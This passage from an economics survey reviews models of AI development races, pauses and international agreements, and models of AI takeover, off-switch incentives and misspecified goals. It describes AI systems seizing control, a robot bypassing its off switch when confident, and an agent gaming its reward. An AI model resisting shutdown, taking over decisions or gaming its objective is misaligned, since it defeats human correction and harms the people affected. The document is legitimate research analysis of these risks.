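The pauses and risk ceilings described so far need a regulator that every laboratory obeys. Without one, each developer chooses its own speed, and a developer that slows down may lose the market to one that doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this trade-off for companies and for governments, which may avoid safety rules they expect other countries to skip. Even a firm with no rivals may move too fast, because it bears only part of the damage it causes. Models of competition add rivals who would all suffer the same catastrophe, and their results differ on whether a worse catastrophe would make those rivals more careful.

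### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first version of their 2016 article, has the simplest model. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams.

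Suppose there are two teams, μ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. But either team could then cut its safety by one percentage point and raise its chance of winning by one point. The better odds would add 0.01 to its expected payoff, and the extra danger would subtract only 0.005, because the danger matters only if the team would have won anyway, which happens half the time. Both teams therefore keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at s = 0.5. Each team is as likely to win as before, but the winner's AI now causes a disaster half the time, so each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25.

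With n teams, the level of safety they settle on is

s = μ/(e · n),

or complete safety if this is above 1. The risk of disaster in the example rises to 67 percent with three teams and 80 percent with five. It falls to zero if two teams halve their enmity, or if μ doubles so that skill matters more than risk-taking.

More information makes the race more dangerous. The risk of catastrophe is 50 percent when neither of the two teams knows its own skill or its rival's. It rises to 67 percent when each team knows its own skill, and stays there when each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking more risk, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Teams that know neither skill level can't adjust to a close race, so they choose an intermediate level of safety.

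### The number of firms and their resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can always be safer if it accepts a lower chance of winning. Real firms also have to divide limited money, chips and staff between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how this division depends on the number of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In this model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

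Their model also has a critical number of firms, below which each firm expects to gain from building AGI. Above that number, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that builds it, but the firms still race. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

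Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. If the number of firms is below the critical number, they also make AGI safer, because firms can do more safety work while also developing AGI faster. Above that number, they make it more dangerous. Restricting access to computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

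Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from a believable commitment to go slowly, because its rivals respond by slowing down too. A public project that put safety first could have the same effect. Both results depend on how strongly rivals respond, and the results of other models are less encouraging.

### When profit-seeking firms would slow down

Firms in these two models choose their level of safety once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can set their speed anywhere between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions, rises at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

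A firm moving at full speed raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms *race*, moving at full speed, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If they *pace*, moving along the threshold at speed g, profits grow at only g · (α − β), but there is no danger.

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ, and firms discount future profits at a rate r. As a multiple of current yearly profits, a firm's future profits are then worth

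1/(r − g · (α − β)) if both pace, and

1/(r + λ − (α − β)) if both race.

Pacing pays more if

λ > (1 − g) · (α − β).

The right side is the profit growth that the firms give up by moving together at the safe speed.

For example, let α be 20 percent a year, β 10 percent and r 12 percent, and let safety advance at half of full speed. There are then three regions:

- Below a hazard of 5 percent a year, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Permanent pacing is not, because either firm would gain by breaking away, even if its rival then raced too.
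- Between 5 and 10 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. At 8 percent, pacing is worth about 14 years of current profits and racing only 10. But a firm that expects its rival to keep racing will race as well, because slowing down alone would lose ground without removing the danger for long.
- Above 10 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and a policy of always racing is not. A firm that was ahead would do better to wait at the threshold until its rival caught up. Waiting would cost it 10 percent a year in profit growth, which is less than the hazard it avoids.

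Firms may therefore race even when both would be better off pacing. They can pace if each can see the other's capabilities and expects the other to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can then sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks away.

Greater danger gives firms in this model more reason to hold back, because a disaster would destroy their own profits. Faster safety progress does too, because firms then give up less by moving at the safe speed. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed, the boundaries between the regions would fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2 and 4 percent.

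But the firms are far less cautious than a planner would be. By Jones's stopping rule, a planner choosing between 5 and 10 percent growth in consumption would prefer the slower path at any hazard above about 0.8 percent, because a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. The firms count only their lost profits, so they would choose the slower path only if the hazard were at least 5 percent. Their thresholds also rise in proportion to profit growth, so firms in a booming market would accept an even higher hazard.

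Firms may also keep racing if safety has fallen too far behind. At a hazard of 8 percent, two firms that have already passed the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about three years. During a longer pause, they would lose too much growth and still face the danger throughout.

### What rivals can hide

A firm can build a more capable model in secret and reveal it later. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Only at deployment does the model become visible to the rival and start to earn profits and create risk. A firm that starts racing can therefore go undetected for the length of the lag. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival can never close.

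In the example, how long a lag pacing can survive depends heavily on the hazard. At a hazard of 6 percent a year, pacing survives a lag of up to three years. At 5.2 percent, just above the level at which pacing becomes worthwhile, it survives a lag of only about seven months. Above 10 percent, firms can keep pacing whatever the lag.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the lag, which would make restraint easier to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, but in their model teams learn about each other's skill and then make a single decision, so nobody can reward or punish restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other's progress and respond to it. Their model is the better guide to monitoring an agreement, because AI companies make many decisions over several years. Armstrong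 and colleagues' result is still a useful warning about publishing who is ahead when no agreement exists.

### When a worse catastrophe deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. Two rivals decide when to deploy an AI that gives the first to do so everything of value. The AI is safe with probability π and otherwise causes ruin. If V is the prize, D is the cost of ruin to each rival and I is the cost of the investment, the payoffs are

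π · V − (1 − π) · D − I for the rival that deploys first, and

−(1 − π) · D for the rival that waits.

Each rival bears the same expected cost of ruin whether it deploys first or the other does, so that cost doesn't affect its choice. Suppose the AI has a 70 percent chance of being safe, the prize is 10, ruin costs 30 and the investment costs 1. Deploying first has an expected payoff of −3 and waiting has one of −9, so both rivals try to be first even though each expects to lose. If ruin costs 90 instead, the payoffs are −21 and −27, and deploying first is still better by 6.

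Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which rivals deploy despite an expected loss. In this example, the region runs from 1.4 to 14.3. Tripling the loss from ruin raises the upper end to 40, because rivals still deploy at the same prizes but need a much larger one to break even.

This result depends on the assumption that if one rival waits, the other deploys anyway, with the same chance of ruin, so waiting can't prevent a catastrophe. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

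Suppose instead that if one rival waits, there is some chance that the other also waits, in which case both get zero. If ruin means a loss of 30, waiting is better when that chance is above 67 percent. If ruin means a loss of 90, waiting is better when the chance is above 22 percent. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a worse catastrophe makes waiting more attractive as long as there is some chance that the other rival will wait too.

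Tan defends the assumption by placing the game at the end of a race, when a rival's deployment is the default. This may fit two developers who are days from finishing and can't see or contact each other. It fits the earlier years much less well, because rivals can still respond to each other's choices. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, a developer that races because it treats its rival's speed as fixed can lead that rival to speed up.

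Tan also considers a developer that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If it puts the chance of a safe outcome at 70 percent for its own AI and 60 percent for its rival's, it expects deploying first to lower the chance of ruin by ten percentage points. That raises the expected benefit of deploying first by 3 if the loss from ruin is 30, and by 9 if the loss is 90. In this case, a larger loss gives the developer more reason to hurry. At least one developer must be wrong if both think their own AI is safer.

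Tan proposes two remedies. One is to require developers to post a deposit that they lose if they deploy an AI without independent certification. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of ruin to each rival, which Tan acknowledges no one could pay if ruin meant extinction. The other is for the winner to share the prize with the loser. In the example with a cost of 30, the loser would have to receive 47 percent of the prize to remove the incentive to deploy too soon. Developers would have to believe the promise to share in advance, when the future winner may be about to become powerful enough to break it.

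### When states would choose a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would choose to pause the development of superintelligence out of self-interest. Each state either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. Pausing carries no risk. A safe win is worth 1, and both states lose C in a catastrophe.

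In this example, two states are equally capable, and losing without a catastrophe is worth nothing to either. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance to 82 percent. The table shows how bad a catastrophe must be, under the model's formulas, before the states stop racing.

| Assumptions | Mutual pause becomes stable | Mutual pause becomes the only stable outcome |
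|---|---|---|
| Losing safely is worth nothing | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Losing safely is worth 0.3 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Losing is worth nothing, but the winner is harder to predict | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

Between the two values in each row, a state will pause only if it expects its rival to pause, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Above the second value, it will pause whatever its rival does, because pausing alone lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent. A state that pauses alone still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and its victory would be safe. In Tan's model, pausing alone would not lower the risk at all, so no cost is high enough to stop the race.

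States of unequal strength may choose differently. If one state has an 88 percent chance of winning when both behave alike, it will pause at any C above about 1.4, even against a rival that is racing. The weaker state will race at any C below about 3.6, because cutting safety is its best chance of overtaking the stronger one.

In this game, one state still wins even when both pause, so the "moratorium" amounts to developing superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety. A true ban would offer no prize to either side, and nobody knows how to make development perfectly safe.

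Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They point to open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This is evidence that concern has spread, but it doesn't show how governments weigh a catastrophe against military or economic supremacy, or whether they believe pausing would reduce the risk.

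### How much of the danger comes from racing

The models so far explain why rivals might race but give little indication of how much racing adds to the risk. Gan estimates this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using the same model of AI takeoff as in his work on pauses. Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future profits of all three. Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A one-year lead over a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds against that rival by 2.5.

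A laboratory will delay for a month only if the delay lowers the industry's cumulative risk by at least about 8.3 percentage points. The delay reduces the laboratory's expected payoff by 2.75 percent, of which 0.25 comes from discounting and 2.5 from worse odds of winning the prize. The risk must fall by three times that much because the laboratory counts only the third of the danger that falls on its own future profits. Under a rule that bound all three laboratories, no one's odds would change and all of the danger would count, so a fall of just 0.25 points would justify a month's delay.

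The table shows the effect of removing each reason for racing.

| Who decides, and what they consider | Fall in cumulative risk needed for a month's delay | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing laboratories | 8.3 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Laboratories that still compete for the prize but count all the danger they cause | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
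| Laboratories with no prize for speed | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing therefore adds 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The share due to the prize depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize first eliminates 91 percent of the increase. If the laboratories already count all the danger they cause, removing the prize eliminates only the remaining 39 percent. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, racing adds 21 points, and the prize accounts for 44 percent of them on average.

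These figures measure the effect of racing only if Gan's assumptions are right. He assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, and sets the importance of the prize to produce that result. He also assumes that they know how dangerous their work is. A laboratory that wrongly thought the danger was small might go just as fast with no rival, and a rule that removed the prize would then achieve much less.

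In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the chance of catastrophe depends on how many laboratories are racing. With two, each spends 11 percent of its computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five, the share spent on capability research reaches its maximum of 95 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent.

One laboratory's restraint helps, but much less than a common rule. If only one laboratory adopts the rule's research share, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. This supports the claim that rivals respond to a commitment, but the response is weak.

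Gan also considers laboratories that publish all their capability findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each one's research raises the danger from all three, so they slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies could delay publication or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. The model also leaves out deliberate misuse of the published methods.

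The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, instead commits them to internal safety controls, independent audits and board oversight, but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model it would not slow the race. Even if it led every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent, because the laboratories would also raise capability research to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. The model probably exaggerates that response, because its laboratories earn nothing from customers during the race.

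### Agreements between rival countries

A rule shared by developers in one country doesn't bind developers in another. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind and learns partly by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap closes.

National safety rules can backfire in this setting. If the follower races, a limit on monthly risk in the leading country lowers the danger from that country's own AI but raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The limit slows the leader most when AI is already very capable, which gives the less careful follower time to catch up.

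If both countries pause for 24 months and continue their safety research, the global chance of catastrophe falls to 7 percent. This assumes the danger ends everywhere once one country completes its AI safely. If the follower must also get through its own dangerous period, the chance after the same pause is 79 percent.

An agreement must also remove the incentive to cheat. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country secretly advances and its rival doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it resumes development and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. That chance is enough to deter a country that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but a country that cheated anyway would still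 succeed about two times in three.

Monitoring must detect a cheater before it catches up, and the time available shrinks during the pause because growing computing power lets a secret programme that begins later move faster. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months after a year of pausing and 5.7 after two years. Monitoring must therefore become more intensive to keep the same chance of timely detection. At the start, it lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, which is less than the 1.5 the country gains from cooperating. By month 24, it would lower the payoff by 1.8.

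In the example, the agreement therefore remains worth its cost until month 18.9. Several changes would move that date:

- Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, but doubling the cost prevents it from starting.
- If the countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.
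- If a country needs two months to restart its programme after detecting cheating, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.
- If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement is then possible at the original cost of monitoring, but one could start if monitoring cost half as much.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In his takeoff model, that chance is 80 percent at the start of the pause. A country that caught its rival cheating would then stay paused because resuming the race would be too dangerous, and the rival knows this, so monitoring can't deter it. After about six months, safety research has lowered the risk enough to make the threat of resuming the race believable, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A high risk of catastrophe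 can therefore undermine an agreement as well as motivate one, because it makes countries less willing to punish cheating.

Cooperation is worth less if the danger is much lower. When a takeoff at full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the agreement is worth its original monitoring cost for only the first few days. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement is worth it for about five months.

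The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* calls for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040, nearly twice as long as the longest of these agreements. The countries could make a long pause easier to sustain by also limiting the growth of computing power, since that growth gives them less and less time to respond.

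## What the models assume about control over AI

In most of the models so far, people build an AI, race to finish it or pause it, but the AI itself takes no actions. Loss of control appears only as part of a number, such as the hazard rate λ or the one-time risk δ. No one in these models tries to switch an AI off and fails. Jones's planner can switch the AI off on any day, and Gan's laboratories can stop developing theirs whenever they choose.

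Whether a planner should use AI at all can depend on whether the AI can be switched off. Suppose a planner has log utility, Jones's value of life and a discount rate of 2 percent. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and by 10 percent with it, but the AI brings a 1 percent yearly hazard of extinction. If the planner can switch the AI off, it should run the AI for ten years. If nobody can, the hazard lasts forever and welfare is 311, compared with 350 without AI, so the planner should never start.

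A few economists have modelled AI systems as agents with goals. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, asked what determines how humans and such systems divide resources. The answers in later models vary widely, depending on the AI's goals and whether it needs people.

### Why fast growth may require an AI takeover

Growiec and Prettner expect transformative AI to take over the most important decisions, after which people can no longer interfere. One reason is that each firm can cut costs by letting AI decide, and a firm that keeps slower human managers loses business to firms that don't. Armies face similar pressure. The other reason is that an AI with almost any open-ended goal can pursue it better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. Growiec and Prettner also expect one AI to end up dominant, because it can run copies of itself on all the available hardware.

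Their growth model leads to the same conclusion. Production needs hardware to do the physical work and software to provide the instructions. Software includes human thinking as well as computer code. If computers can do all the thinking, output can grow as fast as computing hardware. But if people keep any essential task, such as management or military command, they eventually hold back everything else. Society therefore has to choose between fast growth and keeping the off switch, whereas in Jones's model it can have both.

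The argument is stronger for the very long run than for the next few decades. People might keep a veto over a few major decisions without slowing the economy much. Growiec and Prettner accept that transformative AI under human control would raise growth, but their calculations assume growth of only 1.75 percent a year without a takeover. This makes a takeover look more attractive than it should. If growth under human control were 10 percent, the highest risk of immediate extinction that their planner would accept under log utility would fall from 45 to 32 percent.

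After a takeover, what happens to people depends on the AI's goals. It may not value people at all, or it may value only some of what they need to survive. It may also produce something it wrongly counts as good for them, such as a dangerous drug. Even an AI that starts with good goals may ignore side effects that build up later, or stop working after people have come to depend on it.

The table shows some of Growiec and Prettner's illustrative scenarios, which they match to public estimates of the probability of doom. The last column follows from their figures.

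| Scenario | AI arrives | It then takes over | Its goals are wrong at first | Good goals later fail | Doom overall | Doom after a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 95% | 100% | 100% | – | 95% | 100% |
| Aligned ASI Possible | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% | 76% |
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 75% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 65% |
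| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 19% |

The last two scenarios have very different overall probabilities of doom, but a takeover is equally dangerous in both. Growiec and Prettner compare the risk their planner would accept with public estimates of the overall probability of doom. The last column gives a better comparison, because the planner is deciding whether to accept a takeover.

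### When the planner would rather not build it

Growiec and Prettner compare welfare with and without a takeover for four values of γ, the curvature of utility. The table gives the limits beyond which the planner would rather not build the AI, assuming a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent a year after the takeover.

| γ | Highest chance of immediate extinction | Earliest date for certain extinction | Highest long-run hazard |
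|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years | 8.9% a year |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years | 1.7% a year |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 0.009% a year |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | 0.00004% a year |

The last column applies when the hazard rises with consumption towards an upper limit. If the hazard instead keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, a planner with a γ of 1.5 or 2 would essentially never accept the AI.

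At γ = 0.7, utility grows faster than the planner discounts it, so a successful takeover has infinite value. The result for log utility (γ = 1) is also hard to accept, since the planner would let everyone die in 42 years, including most of today's children, because consumption would first rise about 300,000-fold. Growiec and Prettner prefer γ = 1.5, but they warn that the actual decision may fall to a few political leaders or chief executives who are unusually willing to take risks. The rows with low γ may describe those people better.

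The very low limits for γ above 1 also depend on Growiec and Prettner's assumption that utility is zero at subsistence, the least a person needs to survive. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that much. If average consumption is $40,000 a year, subsistence would be 85 cents a year. People today would then be so close to the maximum possible utility that growth could add almost nothing. The table shows what this implies about the value of life, and how the results change if a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model.

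| γ | Implied value of a year of life | Highest chance of immediate extinction | The same, if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 years of consumption | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 432 years | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 years | 0.001% | 8% |

Setting subsistence at $1,000 a year similarly raises the limit at γ = 1.5 to about 10 percent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that with realistic risk aversion, society should avoid transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe. That conclusion comes mostly from the extreme value their model puts on life. With Jones's value of life and γ = 1.5, the planner would still refuse a takeover in the first four scenarios above, but would accept one in the last two if the later failures took 50 years to happen.

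Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the danger. Under log utility, it would give up 87.5 percent every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is this large because the model's economy grows by 30 percent a year. People would at first consume an eighth of what they do today but would return to today's level within seven years, so the planner would be accepting a delay of roughly seven years in becoming rich. Growiec and Prettner compare these percentages with the tiny share of income that the world now spends on safety, but today's economy could not support such a sacrifice.

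### What a superintelligence would gain from people

Growiec and Prettner assume that an AI with the wrong goals reduces human welfare to zero. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, objects that economists have rarely asked whether such an AI would have any reason to treat people well. Thompson grants that the AI cares nothing for human welfare and always wants more resources. In the example, it wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson considers four cases:

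- **People can punish the AI.** It trades for zinc instead of stealing it, provided that punishing theft costs people less than putting up with it.
- **The AI is too strong to punish but has rivals.** If it takes too much, people move some of their production to a rival's territory.
- **One AI dominates and nobody can escape.** It taxes people instead of taking everything, because they stop producing much if they can't keep any of it.
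- **The AI has only one chance to take anything.** People produce just enough to live on until the AI pays them in advance for more.

The third case resembles Mancur Olson's theory of why a settled autocrat takes less than a passing bandit. Let S be what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it gets each year from taxes. The discount factor δ measures the AI's patience: it is the value today of one unit next year. (In this case only, δ does not mean a one-time risk.) The AI chooses taxes if

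δ · (S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40. The AI then prefers taxing to taking everything if δ is at least two-thirds. At a δ of 0.9, taxing forever is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 190. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it doesn't age and people can back it up. On this view, training AI systems to care only about the short term could backfire, since an impatient AI has more reason to take everything.

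Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI is also impatient. The argument shows that a powerful AI with bad goals wouldn't inevitably cause extinction. An AI that relied on people to run its power stations and chip factories would have a strong reason to keep them alive.

### Whether it would still need human output

The protection disappears if machines can do the work. Suppose the AI seizes the mines and its robots produce 50 units a year. Taking everything now yields 100 in the first year and 50 in each later year, compared with 40 every year from taxes. The AI does better by taking everything, however patient it is. Thompson rules this out by assuming that s is always less than T.

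Thompson defends this assumption using comparative advantage, arguing that even an AI that is better at everything should leave mining to people and use its computing power for harder problems. But the argument holds only if computing power and robots remain scarce. In AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek*, Korinek explains that comparative advantage makes a beneficial exchange possible but doesn't guarantee that people can live on what they earn.

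People also need land, energy and food, which the AI could use for other things. Suppose a plot of land supports a worker who produces 5 tonnes of zinc a year, while machines on the same plot would produce 50. The AI does better by trading with the worker than by leaving the land idle, but it does best by replacing the worker with machines.

A patient AI also has more reason to invest in machines that will replace people. It might tax people for 20 years while it builds those machines and then take everything. In that case, human output would delay the loss but not prevent it. Thompson's other cases have similar weaknesses. If several AIs agree not to compete, people have nowhere better to go. Refusing to produce protects only goods that do not exist yet, so it would not protect zinc ore that is already in the ground.

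Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, and suggests that people could pay it to cause less harm. The greater the harm, the more people would be willing to pay. But they would need to offer something the AI wanted and couldn't simply take.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargaining between people and an AI. If the AI's bargaining position is strong enough, people end up below their baseline even when the AI depends on them completely. An early agreement gives people little security, because the AI can seek better terms as it becomes more powerful.

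### Why a reward is an incomplete contract

Another group of models starts earlier, when designers choose the AI's goals. The designer and the AI have what economists call a *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent whose interests may differ. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward with an employment contract. A perfect contract would specify what the agent should do in every situation, but real contracts leave gaps because nobody can foresee everything and courts can't verify some of what matters. Rewards have gaps too, because designers can't foresee everything and don't know how to turn some human values into a reward.

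One AI system earned points in a boat-racing game by circling the same targets without finishing the race. Measuring one task better can also worsen the overall result. Schools that pay teachers according to test scores may get more test preparation and less creative teaching, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, rewarding a self-driving car strongly for speed could weaken its incentive to cooperate with other drivers.

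Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. If a company pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, the worker walks around a vase in the way, though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building AI systems that can consult a society's laws and norms. An AI strong enough to ignore the courts, like Thompson's, would also need a reason to obey those laws and norms.

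They also discuss a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. A board may have the right to shut down an AI but lack the information to know when it should. Jones's model assumes a planner with both kinds of authority, so it leaves out the possibility that people gradually lose real authority without any change in the law.

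### When an AI would keep its off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 4, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the person always judges correctly, they will stop the robot whenever the action is harmful, so waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch.

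If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot waits only if e is below one-third. A robot that is certain the action is good will bypass the off switch if it expects the person to make any mistakes. This is sometimes sensible, since a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler switch it off. But a robot that is too confident in its own judgment is hard to correct. Making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies also makes it less useful.

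This result depends on the robot having the goal of serving the person and learning what they want only from their choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot could learn this another way, it might disable the switch first and decide later. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds further reasons for an AI to disable the switch when it and the person each see only part of the situation. Thompson's AI gives no weight to human welfare, so uncertainty about what people want would not make it hesitate. The off-switch game is therefore useful for designing an AI, but it offers no protection against one already built with the wrong goal.

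### What happens when a goal leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an AI whose goal covers only part of what people value. Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. People's utility is the sum of these four quantities, and because resources are limited, the sum of their squares can be at most 100.

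Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, so utility is 16. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. At first, this helps, because the system can use spare resources and shift others to where they add more. If all four reach 5, utility is 20, the highest possible. But the system can still increase its reward by cutting diversity and well-being. If neither can fall below zero, both end at 0, while revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each. The system's reward has then risen from 4 to 14.1, while people's utility has fallen to 14.1, below the initial 16.

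The lower limit makes a large difference. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 4, the system would end at about 5.8, 5.8, 4 and 4. Utility would be 19.7, so people would still gain from an incomplete goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if trade-offs between the things people value eventually become harmful and at least one thing missing from the AI's goal can fall far enough. In Growiec and Prettner's version, the missing item is something people need to survive, such as fresh water or oxygen, and extinction follows.

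Designers could prevent this by making the system leave everything outside its goal unchanged. In the example, revenue and engagement would rise to 3.7 each and utility to 19.5. But designers would have to protect even things they hadn't thought to list. They could instead revise the goal regularly to cover whatever people most need at the time. This works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for them to respond and lets them keep changing its goal. Combining the two methods leads to the best outcome, a utility of 20. Neither method helps after a takeover like the one Growiec and Prettner model, because people can no longer correct the AI.

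The problem also arises in ordinary businesses. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes AI agents that use real resources to meet measurable targets while ignoring what people intended. Using another AI to check the work may create false confidence if both have the same blind spots. Catalini and colleagues therefore treat alignment as ongoing maintenance that designers can't finish before release.

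### Extinction, survival without control, and control by a few

"Catastrophe" can refer to three outcomes that these models often mix together. The first is extinction. The second is survival without control, in which people might still be numerous and rich but AI makes the decisions that matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts this loss of control as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. In the third, AI obeys only a few people, who no longer need anyone else's work or consent.

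| Model | Extinction | Survival without control | Control by a few people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Yes, with utility of zero | Only through its effect on consumption | No, because one planner chooses for everyone |
| Growiec and Prettner | Yes, with utility of zero | Yes, but no better than extinction | No, because the calculations leave out inequality |
| Thompson | No, people survive even when the AI takes everything | Yes, as taxation or slavery | No, because humanity acts as one player |
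| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Only if the AI's goal omits something people need to live | Yes, as a loss of anything people value | No, because there is one principal |
| Armstrong and colleagues | As a disaster that leaves every team with nothing | No | Partly, as a loss to rival teams |

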